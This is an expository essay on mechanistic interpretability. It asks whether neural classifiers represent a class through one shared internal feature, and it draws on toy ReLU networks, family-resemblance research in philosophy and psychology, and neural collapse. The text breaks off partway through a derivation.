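# How Neural Classifiers Group Inputs Without a Single Shared Internal Feature

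## What it means for a class to share an internal feature

A neural classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and gives it one label from a fixed list. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the network's labels mostly match those in a collection of examples, so nobody writes the rules by hand. The trained network can give the same label to inputs that look very different, such as "dog" for both a terrier asleep on a sofa and a greyhound seen from behind.

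A class shares an internal feature when one thing inside the network responds to every member of the class and the label follows from that response. Networks sometimes label dogs this way, but a network can also label every dog correctly without any feature that responds to all of them. The difference matters to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks by their internal workings, because researchers who want to find a concept in a network, monitor it or switch it off usually assume that there is one thing to find.

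### From pixels to a label

Four pixels are enough for an example. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), in *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture, take a grey 2×2 image with brightness values 56, 231, 24 and 2 and score it for three classes: cat, dog and ship. Each class has one weight per pixel and a constant, the bias. The score is the weighted sum of the pixels plus the bias. For dog it is

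1.5 × 56 + 1.3 × 231 + 2.1 × 24 + 0.0 × 2 + 3.2 = 437.9

The same arithmetic with the other classes' weights gives −96.8 for cat and 60.75 for ship. (The slide shows 61.95 for ship because it omits the bias of −1.2.) These scores are called logits. Dog has the largest logit, so the label is "dog".

Programmers often convert logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. In the textbook chapter *Softmax Regression*, logits of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 for cat, chicken and dog become probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. Softmax never changes the order of the classes, and adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. The label therefore depends only on which logit is largest, whatever its absolute value.

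So far the pixels go straight to the logits, which works badly on real pictures because the meaning of a pixel depends on its neighbours. *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter on networks with intermediate layers, gives the case of a bright pixel in a photograph of clothing, which might belong to a sleeve, a handbag strap or a collar. Neural networks deal with this by computing other quantities first. ESIEE's *Neural Networks*, course notes from a French engineering school, write a small network as

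h = ReLU(xW₁ + b₁)
z = hW₂ + b₂

Here x is the list of pixel values, W₁ and W₂ hold weights, b₁ and b₂ hold biases, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Without ReLU, the two lines would reduce to a single weighted sum. The list h is the activation vector, which contains one number for each of the layer's units, or neurons, for this input. We can think of h as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons. The second line is the readout, which computes the same kind of weighted sum as in the four-pixel example, but from h instead of the pixels. Large classifiers have many layers before the readout, but they commonly end with this step.

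### What the members of a class can have in common

"These inputs have something in common" can be a claim about the inputs, the inside of the network, or its output. Inputs labeled "dog" may share an attribute, which is a property of the input itself, such as having fur. They may share an internal feature, which is a variable inside the network that is active for all of them and helps produce the label. Or they may share only the output, in that the dog logit was the highest for each of them. The claim about the output is true of any set of inputs that get the same label, including mislabeled ones, so it gives no information about how the network works. It becomes misleading when a writer moves from "the network groups these inputs" to "the network represents this group", which is a claim about the inside of the network.

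Attributes shared by the members of a class are poor evidence that a network represents the class with a shared internal feature. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) describes classifiers that separate huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Huskies have many attributes in common, but such a network can classify them without using any of them. The lack of a common attribute is no better evidence that a shared feature is absent, because a network may still build a single internal variable for a category whose members are linked only by overlapping similarities.

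Some of the confusion comes from the word "feature." Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use it both for a component of a network and for a property of an input, such as a curve or a positive sentiment. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. Here, "feature" refers to a component of the network and "attribute" to a property of the input.

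An invented class on the four-pixel grid shows how a shared output can exist without a shared feature. Let each pixel be bright (1) or dark (0), which allows sixteen images, and let the class be "horizontal stripe": one row bright, the other dark. Give the network two hidden neurons:

A = ReLU(top-left + top-right − bottom-left − bottom-right − 1)
B = ReLU(bottom-left + bottom-right − top-left − top-right − 1)

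Neuron A equals 1 for the top stripe and 0 for the other fifteen images. Neuron B does the same for the bottom stripe. The readout computes A + B as the logit for "stripe" and compares it with a fixed logit of 0.5 for "not a stripe". It labels all sixteen images correctly, but neither neuron responds to both stripes, so the network groups them only in the readout. The raw pixels don't supply a common variable either, because any weighting of the pixels that gives each stripe a score of 1 gives the fully bright image, which is not a stripe, a score of 2.

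Adding a third neuron, C = ReLU(A + B), and having the readout use only C changes none of the labels, so the labels alone can't distinguish the new network from the original. But the new network has a shared internal feature, because C is 1 for both stripes and 0 for everything else, and the logit depends on C. Setting C to zero removes both stripes from the class, whereas setting A to zero in the original network removes only the top stripe.

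In the network without C, A + B is also a single number that is high for both stripes, but it does not count as a shared feature because only the readout computes it. Every classifier with a linear readout computes a weighted sum of the last layer for each class, and that sum tends to be higher for the class's members. If these sums counted, every class in every such network would have a shared feature. The variable must therefore exist before the readout, as C does. This distinction is slight in the last hidden layer, so a claim to have found a shared feature there is stronger if the feature already appears in an earlier layer.

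### Distributed does not mean unshared

Much of the early search for concepts examined neurons one at a time, which is easy to do. But dog inputs may share a feature even if no single neuron detects dogs, because the feature can be a direction, which is a fixed weighting of a layer's neurons. Multiplying each neuron's activation by its weight and adding the results gives one number, the projection of the activation vector onto the direction. A single neuron is the special case in which one unit has all the weight. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of the units that interpretability researchers study, describes how an interpretable unit can be spread across many neurons as a direction of this kind.

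Every member of a class can share a feature that is too weak to notice in any single neuron, because the feature can be a direction spread evenly across many neurons. Suppose that every dog raises each of a thousand neurons by 0.032, while unrelated influences make each neuron vary independently by about 0.3. Each neuron's shift is only about a tenth of its ordinary variation, so nobody inspecting neurons one at a time would notice it. But if we add up all the neurons, weighting each by 0.032 so that the squares of the weights sum to roughly one, the shifts total about 1.0 while the variation of the total stays near 0.3. The signal is then over three times the noise.

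Evidence against single-neuron concepts therefore doesn't settle whether a class shares an internal feature. Freiesleben reviews network dissection, a 2017 method that measures how far the image region that most excites a unit overlaps the region a person has marked as, for example, an airplane. The best published examples overlapped by about 30 per cent, and the method's threshold for a match was only 4 per cent. In ResNet, a widely used image classifier, up to 37 units matched "airplane". In follow-up experiments, removing units reduced performance on the affected class by about 8 per cent on average, though by 50 per cent in one extreme case. Freiesleben concludes that networks do not represent human concepts in individual units, and the results support that. They don't show whether all airplanes share one direction across the 37 units or each unit responds to only some of the airplanes,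 because the number of matching units would be the same in both cases.

Single neurons are also poor candidates for a shared feature because many of them are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer encodes more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. This works when few features are active at once, though the features interfere with each other somewhat. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* discusses. For example, a layer could have two neurons and just two features, along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but there are no more features than neurons, and the two directions separate the features perfectly. In their survey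 of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature, and they still treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

A neuron that responds to both dogs and cargo ships is not a dog feature, though a direction in activation space that gives that neuron some weight may well be one. Why the neuron responds to both hardly matters to whether the class shares a feature.

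A shared feature can still be a single neuron. Barez and colleagues explain that where a layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, the neurons are special directions and a single one can carry a concept. The residual stream of a transformer is the running total to which each layer adds its output. No operation there singles out individual neurons, so a feature may lie along any direction. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) makes a new case for neurons as the unit of analysis, so a search for shared features would be incomplete if it skipped neurons or looked only at them.

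### Competing definitions of "feature"

Even researchers who distinguish features from attributes disagree about what a feature is. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, lists four current uses of the term: an individual neuron, a linear direction, an element of a learned dictionary, and a component of a circuit (a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour). The dictionary is a large set of elements, called latents, from a sparse autoencoder, a second model that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses "feature" to mean an element of such a dictionary.

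Joshi and colleagues call any subspace of a network's representation a feature, but require further evidence to show that it means anything. Barez and colleagues define a feature more strictly, as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. Freiesleben's criteria for representing a concept are similar. A part of the model must become active for instances of the concept, and removing or altering that part must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, also holds that an interpretation is scientifically useful only when it is accompanied by causal validation.

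The definition of "feature" can determine in advance whether a class shares one. If only neurons count, few classes will turn out to share a feature. Almost every class will share one if any subspace counts, because a large enough subspace contains almost anything. If only dictionary elements count, the answer depends on how the dictionary was trained. Williams and colleagues note that researchers' settings make the elements finer or coarser, and that there is no agreed way to choose between the results.

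From here on, a feature is an internal variable (a neuron, a direction or a learned dictionary element) that tracks some property and that later layers use. The definition allows more than one form because Barez and colleagues find good support for the view that some concepts correspond to directions, but substantial counterexamples to the view that all of them do.

The stricter part of the definition is that later layers must use the feature, and work in physics shows why this is needed. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) extracted latents with a clear, validated interpretation from a network that analyses neutrino data, then removed them or wrote them in to see what changed. Across several separately trained dictionaries, this shifted the network's estimate of the neutrino's direction of travel by no more than 0.05 degrees. A different output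 of the same network did change, which showed that it relied on the information while the direction estimate did not, even though the information was readable in both cases. Whether a feature is used therefore depends on which output is being considered, which for a classifier is the label in question.

### The test

A class shares an internal feature if a single variable before the readout is active for all members of the class, inactive for other inputs, and used by later layers.

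Barez and colleagues describe a neuron that would clearly pass. Its activation is high whenever the word "blue" appears and close to zero otherwise, and changing it pushes the output towards or away from blue things. For a class such as dogs, the first condition rules out a greyhound detector, which misses terriers. The second rules out a neuron that is always on or responds to all animals, because it is also active for inputs that aren't dogs. The third rules out a variable that tracks dogs perfectly but has no effect on the label. Only an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations, can reveal that lack of effect.

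Real networks rarely give results as tidy as the stripes. Interference alone keeps most directions from falling to exactly zero, so "active" and "inactive" need thresholds. A variable that covers 95 per cent of a class is also a different finding from one that covers half. Showing that a class shares no feature is harder than showing that it shares one. One good variable is enough to establish a shared feature, but researchers who find none may have searched the wrong layer or looked for the wrong kind of variable.

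## Categories held together by overlapping similarities

A network could label every member of a class correctly even if nothing inside it responds to all of them. Many everyday categories may also lack an attribute that all their members share. Philosophers and psychologists have argued about such categories since the 1950s, and their theories describe several ways to group things without a common attribute. Only some of these ways create a shared internal variable.

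### Wittgenstein on games

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein uses the word "game" as his main example in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He asks what board games, card games, ball games and Olympic games have in common, and tells the reader to look for a common feature rather than assume there must be one. None of the features he considers fits every game. Many games have winners and losers, but a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Patience, a card game for one, has no competition between players. Chess and tennis both take skill, but of different kinds.

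Wittgenstein finds a network of similarities that overlap and criss-cross, as build, eye colour, gait and temperament do among relatives, so he calls them family resemblances. He compares a concept based on them to a thread, which gets its strength from many overlapping fibres even though no single fibre runs the whole length.

Wittgenstein considers the claim that all games have something in common because each has at least one property from a long list. He calls this playing with words, and says we might as well claim that something runs through a whole thread, namely the overlapping of its fibres. His answer is harder to apply to a neural network, because a single neuron could compute "has at least one property from the list", and the common element would then be a physical part of the system.

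Wittgenstein claims less than people often suppose. He doesn't say that every word works like "game", and he allows that we can draw a sharp boundary around "game" for a special purpose, although ordinary use has none. He also doesn't offer "shares enough properties with other games" as a better definition. Lupyan (2026) stresses this last point in the encyclopedia article *Categorization* and reads Wittgenstein as saying that people impose a definition on a category to suit their goals.

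He also gives no theory of what happens in a learner's head. When we explain "game" by giving examples, he writes, we expect the learner to go on to use the examples in a certain way, not to spot a common feature that we couldn't put into words.

Scholars still disagree about how to interpret Wittgenstein's remarks on family resemblance. In an influential reading from the early 1960s, Renford Bambrough took them to solve the problem of universals, the question of what all the things under one general word have in common. Hommen (2025) returns to this reading and the criticisms of it in *Family resemblance and the problem of universals*. *Philosophical Investigations 65ff*, a paper on the remarks, quotes Bambrough's contrast between the nominalist, who holds that games have nothing in common except that we call them games, and the realist, who insists that they must have something more in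 common. In a classifier, the nominalist's position would correspond to a class whose members share only the output label.

### What people list and how they sort

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, systematically followed Wittgenstein's advice to look at whether the members of a category have anything in common. They took six common categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) and chose 20 items from each, ranging from very typical to doubtful. Each of 400 students listed the attributes of six items, with 90 seconds for each, so 20 students described each item. Rosch and Mervis weighted each attribute by the number of items in the category that had it, from 1 to 20. An item's family resemblance score was the sum of the weights of its attributes.

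In four of the six categories, only one attribute applied to all 20 items, and in the other two, none did. Three of those four attributes also applied to many things outside the category, such as "you eat it" for fruit.

The family resemblance scores also matched typicality ratings, in which other subjects had judged how well each item fitted their idea of the category. The rank correlations ran from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. For example, a chair has many attributes in common with other furniture and people consider it a good example, while a telephone has few and came last among the 20 items.

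People who heard about the experiment often insisted that the members of a category must have a lot in common, even when they couldn't name any shared attributes. Rosch and Mervis explain that people think first of typical examples, which do have a lot in common. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared only 2. For clothing, the numbers were 21 and 0. A researcher who tests a network only on typical dogs could make the same mistake and conclude that all dogs share an internal feature.

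People have years of experience with everyday categories, so Rosch and Mervis also invented some. One consisted of the strings JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF and QBLFS, each shown with its letters scrambled. No letter occurs in all six, and the two strings at the ends have no letter in common. Students learned to distinguish categories like this one by getting feedback on their answers. They averaged 2.8 errors on the two middle strings and 5.5 on the two end strings. People can therefore learn a category whose members have no element in common, and they learn its central members first.

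Rosch and Mervis call family resemblance a descriptive principle, not an account of how people process anything. They also found that narrower categories, such as cars and chairs, have many more attributes common to all members, so it is mainly broad categories that lack a common attribute. A category can also have a definition even if some members seem more typical than others. Lupyan cites research in which people rated a triangle with three equal sides as more typical than one with sides of three different lengths, though both fit the definition exactly.

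*Family Resemblance, Conceptual Cohesiveness, and Category Construction* (Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson, 1987) reports that people rarely formed family resemblance categories when they were free to group things as they liked. The researchers had expected them to, on the assumption that such categories come naturally to people. They drew ten cartoon animals that differed in head shape, number of legs, body markings and tail length. If the two versions of each attribute are written as 1 and 0, two of the animals were opposites, 1111 and 0000, and each of the other eight differed from one of these in a single attribute. The subjects had to divide the ten into two equal groups in whatever way seemed natural.

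Sorting by overall resemblance groups 1111 with 1110, 1101, 1011 and 0111. On average, an animal then has 3.2 more matches with its own group than with the other. Sorting by one attribute, such as the number of legs, gives a difference of only 2.0, yet every subject sorted this way.

Medin and colleagues tried several ways to get people to sort by more than one attribute. When the animals had six attributes instead of four, 19 of 20 people still used just one. When the instructions described the animals as two genetically related groups and asked people to use all the information, 49 of 50 still used one. The researchers then gave each attribute three versions, so that no attribute would divide the animals neatly into two groups. Even so, 14 of 41 people found a way to sort by one attribute, for instance by treating some of the medium tails as slightly longer than others. Eight of the 41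 produced the family resemblance groups, but only one of those eight gave an explanation that fitted the idea of family resemblance.

People were more likely to group items by a combination of attributes when they saw a reason for those attributes to go together. Given lists of symptoms, 21 of 38 people grouped imaginary diseases by a pair of symptoms with an obvious link, such as dizziness and earache, and only 7 by an equally correlated pair with no such link. When the items were people described by traits typical of introverts or extroverts, 10 of 14 subjects sorted by overall resemblance in one version of the task, but only 3 of 12 did in another. Medin and colleagues conclude that categories that seem to be held together by family resemblance may share a core factor or cause that tends to produce the surface attributes.

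The two sets of experiments conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks were different. The students who learned letter strings had to learn categories someone else had chosen, while the people who sorted animals made up their own. A classifier trained on labels is like the students, because it has to learn the classes it is given, however odd. But Medin and colleagues doubt that the task explains everything. They cite four earlier experiments in which categories that can be separated by a sum of attributes were no easier for people to learn than categories that can't. A neural classifier differs from people in this respect, because its readout can separate classes only by weighted sums.

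### Prototypes and exemplars

Psychologists have proposed two main ways for a learner to judge category membership without a defining attribute. In prototype theory, the learner stores a summary of the category, usually an average of its members, and compares new items with that. In exemplar theory, the learner stores individual members and compares new items with each of them. *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (Medin and Schaffer, 1978) presents an early version of exemplar theory.

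Both theories need a measure of similarity. Suppose that every attribute on which two items differ multiplies their similarity by *s*, a number between 0 and 1. Two items that differ on *d* attributes then have a similarity of *s* to the power *d*. For a new item x, a prototype p and stored members e₁, e₂ and so on, the similarity of x to the category is

prototype theory: s^d(x, p)
exemplar theory: s^d(x, e₁) + s^d(x, e₂) + …

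In Medin and Schaffer's theory, the probability of choosing a category is the item's summed similarity to that category's stored examples, divided by the total of these sums for all categories. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* defines similarity as *e* to the power −*d*, where *d* is a psychological distance. If that distance adds up the differences on each attribute, similarity is a product of one factor per attribute, as in Medin and Schaffer's theory, because raising *e* to a sum is the same as multiplying the separate powers.

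Multiplying the similarities on individual features allows one important difference to outweigh many similarities. Medin and Schaffer's example is a mannequin, which resembles a human being in most visible ways but isn't classified as one. If the difference between living and lifeless counts heavily enough, its factor is close to zero, and so is the product. Adding the similarities would make the mannequin hard to exclude.

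The theories can disagree even about a category with two known members. Suppose the members are 1111 and 1100. Their average is 1 on the first two attributes and ½ on the last two. Two new items, 1011 and 1010, each differ from this average by 1 on the second attribute and by ½ on each of the last two, so both have a distance of 2 and a similarity of s². Prototype theory therefore treats them as equally good members.

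Under exemplar theory, 1011 fits the category better than 1010. It differs from 1111 on one attribute and from 1100 on three, so its total similarity is *s* + *s*³. The item 1010 differs from each stored member on two attributes, so its total is 2*s*². If *s* is 0.5, the totals are 0.625 and 0.5. The first total is larger by *s*(1 − *s*)², which is positive for every *s* between 0 and 1, so a very close match to one member adds more similarity than a moderate match to both.

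Medin and Schaffer compared exemplar theory with theories that add up the evidence from separate attributes, a group that includes prototype theory. Exemplar theory fitted people's answers better in all four experiments, which used geometric shapes and schematic faces. The best-known evidence for prototypes comes from a 1968 experiment by Posner and Keele, which Lupyan describes. People learned to classify distorted versions of a dot pattern without ever seeing the original. In the test, they classified the original better than new distortions and almost as well as the distortions they had studied. A stored average could explain this result, but so could stored exemplars, because the original closely resembles many of them.

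The two theories are opposite ends of a range. *Relation between the Rational Model and the Context Model of Categorization* proves that a model with several prototypes per category includes Medin and Schaffer's theory as a special case, in which every prototype stands for a single stored member. Between the extremes, a category can have a few prototypes, one for each cluster of similar members. This would suit a disjunctive class, one made up of distinct subclasses.

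Image classifiers often come to choose the class whose average is nearest to the input, and transformers can label an input by comparing it with individual examples. But behaviour alone is weak evidence about which variables a network computes. Lupyan reports that language models, like people, rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin. A system could produce those ratings from a stored average, stored members or something else.

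### An example with five attributes

Suppose that an item either has or lacks each of five attributes, which allows 32 patterns. A class contains every pattern with at least three of the attributes. Ten patterns have exactly three, five have four and one has all five, so the class has 16 members. No attribute is common to the whole class, because each is missing from 5 of the 16 members. Each is also present in 5 of the 16 non-members, so a system that relied on one attribute would label 22 of the 32 patterns correctly.

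Any two members still share at least one attribute, since two sets of three can't fit into five places without overlapping. But three members may have no attribute common to all three, as with 11100, 00111 and 11010.

With a threshold of two attributes instead of three, the class grows to 26 patterns, and even two members can have no attribute in common, as with 11000 and 00111. The pattern 01100 connects them because it shares one attribute with each. *Wittgenstein's Family Resemblance Clustering Algorithm* (2026) describes a method of grouping data inspired by such chains of partial overlap. But a chain needs some limit. The pattern 10000 isn't a member, yet it shares an attribute with 11000, and if that were enough to join, every pattern except 00000 would belong.

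Under either threshold, all the members do have something in common, which is a high enough count of attributes. This resembles the reply that Wittgenstein dismissed as wordplay, because the count isn't a sixth attribute alongside the other five. In a network, however, it is a matter of fact whether anything computes the count before the readout. With x₁ to x₅ standing for the attributes, take the neuron

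N = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ − 2)

Under the rule "at least three", N is 0 for all 16 non-members and 1, 2 or 3 for the members. If the label depends on N, the class has a shared internal feature, which the system creates by computing the count, even though the members have no attribute in common.

Another network can give the same labels without such a neuron. It can use ten neurons, one for each set of three of the five attributes. Each neuron equals 1 if its three attributes are all present and 0 otherwise. The readout adds their values and labels the item a member if the total exceeds 0.5. The network labels all 32 patterns correctly, but each neuron responds to only 4 of the 16 members. As in the stripe example, only the readout's total responds to every member.

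Prototype and exemplar learners differ in the same way. Each attribute averages 11/16 across the 16 members, so an item's distance from the average member depends only on how many attributes the item has. A prototype learner therefore computes the count in another form. An exemplar learner that has stored all 16 members compares the item with each one separately, and produces a variable for the whole class only when it adds up the results. That variable counts as a shared internal feature only if the learner computes it before the readout.

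### A central unit or only pairwise links

We use categories both to decide what belongs and to predict attributes we haven't observed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, compares two simple networks for making such predictions in *Neural Categories* (2008). In his example, a factory sorts objects called bleggs and rubes. A typical blegg is blue, egg-shaped and furry, glows in the dark and contains the metal vanadium. A typical rube is red, cube-shaped and smooth, doesn't glow and contains palladium.

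One network has a unit for each of the five attributes and a link between every pair of units. Training strengthens a link whenever its two attributes occur together. Suppose we show this network a furry, egg-shaped, reddish purple object without specifying whether it glows or what it contains. The units for the known attributes raise or lower the activations of the others until they settle, and the network predicts that the object glows and contains vanadium. The network represents "blegg" as a stable pattern that the five units tend to settle into, without a separate unit for the category.

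The other network has a sixth unit in the centre, which stands for the category, and the attribute units link only to it. Observed attributes push the central unit towards "blegg" or "rube", and the central unit then sets the predictions for the unobserved attributes. For the reddish purple egg, it gives the same answer in a single pass. It also needs fewer links. With a hundred attributes, it would need 100, while the pairwise network would need 4,950. The pairwise network can also oscillate, and it can count evidence twice when its prediction about the glow strengthens its prediction about the metal, which then strengthens the prediction about the glow.

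The two networks' predictions differ when an exception involves two attributes. Suppose that red objects never glow, but that red, furry objects otherwise resemble bleggs. For a red, furry egg, the pairwise network can predict vanadium and no glow, because it has a direct link from colour to glow. The central-unit network predicts vanadium and a glow, because it classifies the object as a blegg from its shape and fur, and bleggs glow. In effect, it treats colour as giving no further information about glow once the category is known.

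Neither network can easily handle every pattern. In Yudkowsky's hypothetical example, a sea-blue colour and a round shape are each strong evidence of vanadium, but together they always mean palladium. Both networks would need extra units for that combination.

He guesses that the brain is closer to the design with a central unit, because that design is fast and uses few resources, and because animals halfway between a cat and a dog are rare. A later comment under the essay calls these assumptions about brains and neural networks dated. Another comment points out that one system can contain both designs. We can recognise a Coke can from a glimpse of its label, then guess what the rest looks like. A car's colour, dents and make are also related, but no category links them.

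One reader objects that the central unit may be more than a convenient shortcut, because correlations between attributes usually have a cause. If bleggs tend to be blue, furry and full of vanadium, one process probably produces bleggs and another produces rubes. "Is it really a blegg?" is then a factual question about whether the blegg process made the object. Cats are a real example, since their DNA produces most of the attributes we recognise them by. The sorting experiments of Medin and colleagues fit this view, because people grouped by overall resemblance mainly when they could see why the attributes went together.

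The objection is convincing for categories like cats, but it is more about the things being classified than about the network. A central unit can be useful for prediction even when the attributes have several unrelated causes, so finding one doesn't prove that the category has a common cause. A common cause doesn't guarantee a central unit either, since a network can recognise huskies, which share ancestry, by the snow in their photos.

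Training can also produce something like a central unit without anyone building it in. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) studied linear networks with one hidden layer that learn to list an item's properties from its name. Their example uses a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Although nobody tells the network which items are animals, one dimension of the hidden layer comes to separate the two animals from the two plants. The network learns this distinction before it learns to tell birds from fish, because the difference between animals and plants accounts for more of the data.

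The mathematics determines such a dimension only up to a rotation of the hidden layer, so it will usually be a direction across many neurons rather than a single neuron. The animals in this small example do share a property, since both can move. But the derivation requires only that properties tend to occur together, so a category held together by family resemblance could also produce a shared direction.

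## How layers combine different cues and subclasses into one class

A simple layer computes weighted sums and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU. With these operations, a network can group unlike inputs under one label in two ways. It can add up many weak cues until the total passes a threshold, or it can form a disjunction, in which each subclass has its own detector and a later layer adds the detectors' outputs. Trained networks mix the two, and they differ in how far they merge the representations of a class's members before the readout.

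### Pooling weak cues

Suppose that a class has 21 cues. Each appears in 70 per cent of members and 30 per cent of non-members, independently of the others. A network that relied on one cue would label 70 per cent of inputs correctly. Now take a neuron that adds up all of them:

P = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₁ − 10)

P is positive when an input has at least 11 of the 21 cues. About 97 per cent of members and 3 per cent of non-members meet this threshold, but only about one member in 1,800 has all 21 cues.

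The cues can have different weights. When they are independent, the most accurate sum weights each cue by the logarithm of its odds ratio, which is the odds of the cue among members divided by its odds among non-members. A cue that appears in 95 per cent of members and 30 per cent of non-members then gets about 2.2 times the weight of one of the original 21.

Independence matters because, if the 21 cues always appeared together, their total would be no more accurate than any one of them.

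An image classifier seems to combine cues in this way to recognise oxen. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) studied ResNet50v2, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. For each neuron, they gathered the image patches that activate it most and used a second model, which matches pictures with text, to find the closest description. Some of the neurons relevant to "ox" matched breeds such as water buffalo, some matched work such as ploughing, and some matched body parts, including three that matched horns. Others matched palm trees, carts and Indian people, all of which often appear with oxen in the training photographs. No neuron matched Angus or Hereford cattle.

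Dreyer and colleagues then generated pictures that contained the accompanying cues but no ox. They measured how well the ox logit separated these from real photographs of oxen using the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen ox photograph scores higher than a randomly chosen generated picture. When the pictures contained only one cue (a person, a palm tree or a cart), the AUROC was above 0.98. With all three, it fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's five highest-scoring labels for more than half of the pictures.

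Three cues that have little effect separately can therefore bring the network close to the label when they appear together. The neurons in this part of the study are in the last hidden layer, so at least some of the adding happens in the readout. The generated pictures contain no oxen, so they can't show whether real oxen also share a single feature. *NeurFlow* (2025) similarly describes image classifiers in general as processing images through groups of neurons that respond to similar visual features, rather than through single neurons.

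### One unit for each subclass

Pooling the raw inputs fails for some classes, however we choose the weights. Take two inputs, each on (1) or off (0), and let the class be "exactly one is on". A threshold on a weighted sum would need weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b such that

w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0 for the two members
b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 for the two non-members

Adding the two conditions for members gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the two for non-members gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, which contradicts it. A hidden layer with one unit for each kind of member solves the problem:

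h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
output = h₁ + h₂

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Activation vector (h₁, h₂) | Output | Member? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | no |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | yes |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | yes |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | no |

The two members activate different units, and their activation vectors are orthogonal (at right angles). The vectors are √2 (about 1.41) apart, but each is only 1 away from the non-members. Grouping by distance would therefore put each member with the non-members before putting it with the other member.

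Disjunction tolerates noise less well than pooling does. If a class has 100 subclasses with one unit for each, and every unit varies independently by about 0.1, the sum of all the units varies by about 1.0, which is as large as the signal from the one active unit. When a network pools cues, most of them contribute some signal, so the noise matters less as the number of cues grows. In a disjunction, 99 of the 100 units contribute only noise, so each unit has to stay close to zero for inputs outside its own subclass. ReLU makes this possible by holding a unit at exactly zero.

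### Is the direction (1, 1) a shared feature?

The direction (1, 1) gives equal weight to h₁ and h₂. Its dot product with the activation vector is 1 for both members and 0 for both non-members, so it tracks the class perfectly. It also affects the output. Removing the part of (1, 0) that lies along (1, 1) leaves (½, −½), whose entries sum to 0. The same happens to (0, 1), so one intervention removes the label from both members. By Barez and colleagues' definition, the direction seems to qualify as a feature.

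But this intervention was bound to work, because the output is h₁ + h₂, which depends only on the part of the vector along (1, 1). Removing the part a readout uses sets its sum to zero in any network. Any direction with two positive weights, such as (1, 0.6), also separates the class, giving both members a positive number and both non-members 0. The fact that a straight boundary separates a class is therefore weak evidence that the network computes a variable for it.

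Setting h₁ to zero is more informative. The input (1, 0) then loses its label and (0, 1) keeps it, so the two members reach the label by separate routes. Compare a different network for the same task:

s = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
t = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
output = s − 2t

This network gives the same four outputs as the network with h₁ and h₂, but unlike that network, it merges the two subclasses before the readout. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce s = 1 and t = 0, so nothing after the hidden layer can distinguish them, and setting s to zero removes the label from both. The unit s still isn't a shared feature of the class, because it is 2 for the non-member (1, 1).

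In the network with h₁ and h₂, the direction (1, 1) belongs to the readout, as A + B does in the stripe example. If the output depended on a further hidden neuron, ReLU(h₁ + h₂), the class would have a shared feature, like neuron C in that example. Setting h₁ to zero would still remove only one kind of member, so intervening in one layer can fail to reveal a merger in the next.

### Neural collapse

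Many classifiers almost completely merge each class in their last hidden layer when training continues after the network already labels every training example correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho reported this in 2020 and named it neural collapse.

Kothapalli (2022), in *Neural Collapse*, a review of the research that followed, gives the definition. Let there be C classes with equally many examples. Let h be an example's activation vector in the last hidden layer, μ_c the average of these vectors for class c, and μ the average of the C class means. The centred mean of a class is m_c = μ_c − μ. As training goes on, four things happen:

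1. The spread within each class shrinks to zero, so that h = μ_c for every example of class c.
2. The centred means become equal in length, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them becomes −1/(C − 1).
3. The readout weights for each class line up with that class's centred mean, up to a scaling that all the classes share.
4. The network chooses the class whose mean is nearest to h.

The cosine is −1/(C − 1) because the vectors m_c are centred, so they must add up to zero. If each has length L and every pair has the same cosine r, the squared length of their sum is CL² + C(C − 1)rL², which is zero only when r = −1/(C − 1). This gives the widest angle that every pair of classes can share. With two classes the vectors point in opposite directions, with three they are 120 degrees apart, and with ten they are about 96 degrees apart.

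The nearest-mean rule follows from the equal lengths and the alignment of the weights. If we measure h from the overall average too, its squared distance from a class mean is

‖h − m_c‖² = ‖h‖² − 2h·m_c + ‖m_c‖²

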